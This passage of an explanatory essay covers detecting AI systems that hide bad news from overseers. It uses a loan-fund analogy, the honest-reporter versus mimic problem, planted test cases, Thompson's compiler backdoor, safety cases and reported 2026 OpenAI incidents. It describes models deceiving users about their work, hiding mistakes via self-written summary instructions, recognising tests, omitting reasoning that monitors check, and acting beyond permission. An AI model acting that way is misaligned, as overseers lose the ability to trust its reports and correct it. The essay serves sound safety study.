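
The assistant at the fund could likewise report either what the payment records imply or what H would conclude from the few records H has read. H's ratings cannot distinguish these two policies on any loan that H doesn't understand independently.

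The SmartVault's developers have one advantage over H in the argument about the two funds, because they have the whole network and not just its answers. An honest reporter and a mimic perform different calculations, so someone who could read them could tell which one training had produced. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could construct a consistent counterexample, however unlikely. They do not claim that the problem is insoluble, and they found it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn honest translation, because the model already has the understanding the reporter needs.

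Christiano and colleagues note that the SmartVault's predictor may have to learn from increasingly sophisticated plans over several rounds of training, but they do not expect this to avoid the problem. In a separate discussion, Christiano said he did not find it very plausible that amplification alone could align AI at every scale. He expected models to eventually rely on knowledge that amplification never brings out and that their distilled successors would therefore never report. He said he was trying to identify the hard cases for his approach and had not become more pessimistic about it.

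### Evidence from outside the models

H can escape the argument by making one of its assumptions false, most simply by looking at something no model has processed. H could call the shipping company's bank, or send someone to the port to see whether the company's ships are sailing.

Christiano and colleagues treat a person who visits the vault as an important extra sensor. Their worst case is an AI that incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself. They are also reluctant to rely on sensors, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may fool every one, and because they would rather not live in a world where people keep adding cameras to protect themselves from their own AI. The fund's assistants only leave out sentences, so a telephone call would be effective against them.

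Checking mainly takes labour, and the amount depends on how rare the hidden news is. If the assistants are hiding a missed payment on 1 percent of loans, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, however large the fund is. If they are hiding one on 0.01 percent of loans, H needs about 30,000 checks for the same chance. Each check also takes more labour as the work becomes harder for a person to understand.

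A model's own account of its work is not raw evidence. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* covers six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, several instances of a model added instructions to their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user. An overseer who read only the summaries could have missed those mistakes. A full transcript is better evidence if nobody can edit it afterwards. OpenAI has since recommended keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

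If developers save early models from before the habit appeared, some available helpers will not have it. Storing these models takes few resources, and keeping the original data also protects rare information from model collapse. But copies of A0, the initial model, may not understand what later models are doing.

Using supervisors from a different developer also casts doubt on that assumption. H would have to pay that developer and give its model access to the fund's records. Even then, the two developers' models may make the same mistakes.

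Retraining on a fixed schedule does not require detecting faults. If H rebuilds the assistants every ten rounds, no inherited fault can last longer than ten rounds. If a rebuild takes as much work as two ordinary rounds, the fund spends a sixth of its effort on rebuilding, and it has to manage with weaker assistants during each rebuild. H also has to change the ratings that produced the habit and keep the current assistants out of the rebuilding.

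Delay gives outside evidence time to arrive before the fund does something it can't undo. If the shipping company's troubles have a 10 percent chance of becoming public each quarter, and H waits two years before lending it more money, H has about a 57 percent chance of hearing about them first. But the fund loses the income from good loans it could have made in the meantime.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows some of the expense and delay that such precautions can cause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, partly to gather more evidence of alignment. Stricter security caused significant costs and delays, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent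 to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

### Planted bad news

H can also create cases in which H knows the truth. Suppose that over a year H adds 50 invented missed payments to the files that the assistants read, and keeps a private list of them. If the assistants don't report one of these, H knows that something went wrong. H can't conclude this when they report no problem with a real loan, because that loan may be healthy.

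This test is powerful if the assistants treat planted and real losses alike. Assistants that hide 90 percent of bad news would leave out about 45 of the 50 planted losses. Even assistants that hide 5 percent would have a 92 percent chance of leaving out at least one.

Planted losses may not look real, however. An actual default produces letters from lawyers and perhaps a fall in the company's share price, while an invented one may consist of a single altered line in a payment history. Suppose the assistants report every loss that they recognise as planted and hide 90 percent of the rest. If they recognise a share r of the tests, the chance that 50 tests expose at least one omission is

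1 − (1 − 0.9(1 − r))^50

| Share of tests the assistants recognise | Chance that 50 tests expose an omission |
|---|---|
| 0% | practically certain |
| 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

The table is encouraging if the assistants recognise most tests but not all. But capable assistants may recognise nearly every test, and a perfect score would then mislead H. If the assistants report all fifty planted losses, a statistician could normally conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that they hide less than about 6 percent of bad news. Here that conclusion holds only for news like the planted news. In the last row of the table, the assistants still hide 90 percent of real losses.

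This can happen even if the assistants have no plan to deceive anyone. If H penalises them for leaving out planted losses, training may teach them to report losses in general, or only losses that look planted. Both behaviours get the same score, just as the honest reporter and the mimic do in the vault. H should therefore keep some planted cases out of training and use them only for measurement.

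Real cases make the best tests. Suppose borrowers have to tell H by post when they miss a payment, a week before the bank's file reaches the assistants. H then knows about real bad news in advance, and nothing in the file distinguishes it from any other loss. But there may be only ten such cases in a year. That is enough to catch assistants that hide 90 percent of bad news, but gives only a 40 percent chance of exposing an omission by assistants that hide 5 percent. The test also misses borrowers who conceal their own troubles, because they will not write to H.

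Planting news has other drawbacks. H has to write the cases without help from the assistants, since a copy of A1 might choose mild ones. The staff who trade loans have to know which losses are invented, or they may sell a sound loan. But the more people know, the more likely an assistant is to read a message containing the list.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. This is useful when a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be facing a test. But a model can also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so a low measured rate does not show that it rarely recognises tests.

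### A fault that survives a clean rebuild

In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a similar problem with compilers. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine code that a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so the existing version compiles the next one.

Thompson showed how to alter a compiler in two ways. The first alteration makes it add a login back door for the attacker when it compiles the program that checks passwords. The second makes it add both alterations when it compiles a new version of the compiler. The attacker can then delete the alterations from the source code. Programmers who read that code will find nothing wrong, and if they use the old compiler to build a new one from it, the new one will contain both alterations.

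The same thing could happen at the fund. Suppose H suspects the assistants and writes a new rating guide requiring every report to mention every missed payment, and the developers replace A5 with a model trained from the original weights. The guide is like clean source code. But if copies of A5 use it to rate thousands of practice reports, they may still rate smooth reports as complete, and the replacement will learn the habit from those ratings. Nobody would find the fault by reading the guide or inspecting the starting weights.

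David Wheeler later developed a check for Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling. It needs the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler of separate origin. The check has three steps:

1. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code. The result, X, has different machine code from the suspect compiler, because the second compiler translates in its own way, but X should follow the same rules when it translates other programs.
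2. X compiles the same source code again, which produces Y.
3. The programmers compare Y with the suspect compiler bit for bit.

A suspect compiler can be checked by compiling its source code with a second compiler, then using the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source code, made by compiling that code with itself, it must be identical to the final output. If it contains a back door that is not in the source code, the output will lack the back door and the two will differ. The second compiler can be slow and old, as long as it doesn't contain the same back door. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source code for faults.

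For this to work, the same input must always produce the same machine code. Neural network training usually isn't repeatable in this way. Two runs on the same data can differ because of random starting values, the order of the examples, or rounding differences when many processors work in parallel. Developers could remove much of this randomness if they were willing to spend the extra resources.

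A greater difficulty would remain, because no rating guide fully determines whether a report deserves a 4 or a 5. Two honest supervisors will rate some reports differently and so train different assistants. Two correct compilers, by contrast, produce programs that behave alike, because the definition of the programming language determines what a translated program must do. H could use another developer's model to rate the practice reports, use the resulting assistant to supervise a second replacement, and compare that replacement with A5. But the two networks would differ even if A5 were sound, so a mismatch would not prove that A5 was unsound.

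H can still compare what the two assistants write. Suppose they treat 31 of 1,000 loans differently, 30 for harmless reasons and one because A5 is hiding a loss. H then has 31 loans to investigate instead of 1,000. But agreement on the other 969 does not prove that the reports on those loans are complete, because both assistants may leave out the same news.

A possible alternative to comparing bits is a mathematical proof. In an informal note based on work with Nathan Sheffield, awestover considers whether someone with a small circuit (a network of simple logical operations) distilled from a larger one could prove to a checker with little computing time what the larger one would do. Efficient proofs exist for some circuits with a regular structure. But awestover argues that the general version is impossible under a standard assumption about computation, because guessing the short proofs would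 be a way to evaluate large circuits faster than experts believe possible. A version that required only a low probability of catastrophe also seemed unworkable. The argument is a sketch, and it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular model.

### Guarantees, bounds and safety cases

To guarantee recovery, a scheme would have to repair every fault that the assumptions allow before the fault did irreversible harm. The argument about the two funds rules out a guarantee based on detection if the models control all the evidence. A scheme with an outside channel could guarantee recovery from some faults. For example, if a person compared every report with the bank's ledger before the fund acted on it, and neither the person nor the ledger ever erred, every missed payment recorded in the ledger would be found. But this checking would take most of the labour that the assistants were meant to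 save.

A probability bound is weaker than a guarantee. H's 300 checks have at least a 95 percent chance of finding an omission if the assistants are hiding missed payments on 1 percent or more of the loans, H chooses the loans at random, and the ledger is accurate. The bound doesn't cover rarer omissions or news that never appears in a ledger. It also applies to only one set of checks, and small risks add up over many rounds. To keep the total risk of irreversible harm over 50 independent rounds near 1 percent, H would have to reduce the risk in each round to about 0.02 percent.

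A safety case is a broader kind of argument, which comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It can combine probability bounds with test results and expert judgement, and it depends on how people will use the system. For example, H could argue that the assistants are safe enough to draft reports for another year, citing the ledger checks, the planted losses and the fact that a person still approves each loan. That argument would no longer apply if H let the assistants approve loans themselves.

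Christiano has listed worst-case guarantees among the most important open problems in his research programme. To obtain them, researchers would have to make models behave acceptably in conditions unlike their training and on inputs designed to cause failure. Both are broad unsolved problems in machine learning, and even stating and proving suitable bounds may require new theory. Christiano was optimistic that researchers would solve the open problems well enough for his approach to work, but did not consider it close to complete.

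### What developers have begun to do

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI would like this documentation to reach the standard of a safety case but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a safety case for AI can easily be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they become more capable.

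Several of the guidelines address self-concealing faults. Under them, developers should check their training data and the programs that score answers to make sure training does not reward cheating. Developers should also, according to The Indian Express, keep those programs from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model scored on its reasoning may learn to omit whatever a monitor looks for. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists further headings from the guidelines, including written dissents before a run, approval by senior leaders, and the ability to roll a model back. In thezvi's judgement, the complete list would greatly improve on current practice but would still not be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

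OpenAI had just dealt with a fault that resembles the one at the fund. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* explains that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done, went ahead with a task without asking, or used outside tools when this could be risky. OpenAI cancelled the release before the public could use the model.

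OpenAI hopes to use the cancelled model's base model for further reinforcement learning and for future models in the GPT-6 series, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. A base model is the network before reinforcement learning, so returning to it removes whatever the cancelled model learned only during that later training, but not a tendency that the base model already had. The deception could also return if OpenAI rewarded the next model in the same way, just as H's ratings would recreate the habit in a replacement for A1. OpenAI was still investigating the causes when it announced the cancellation, and whether the next model is free of the fault will depend partly on what it finds.

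In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company could not yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research. OpenAI therefore trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the test environment. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These layers can limit the harm from an undetected fault, which allows more time for a slow repair.

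OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine its models. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements on 16 November with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can examine saved versions of models, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to staff. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The assessors provide an outside check only to the extent that OpenAI gives them raw evidence, and thezvi argues that they have less access than chief executive Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but not simply because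 a finding is unfavourable.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a common industry standard. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed level of capability. At the first such level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures for its own models because they come from internal code.
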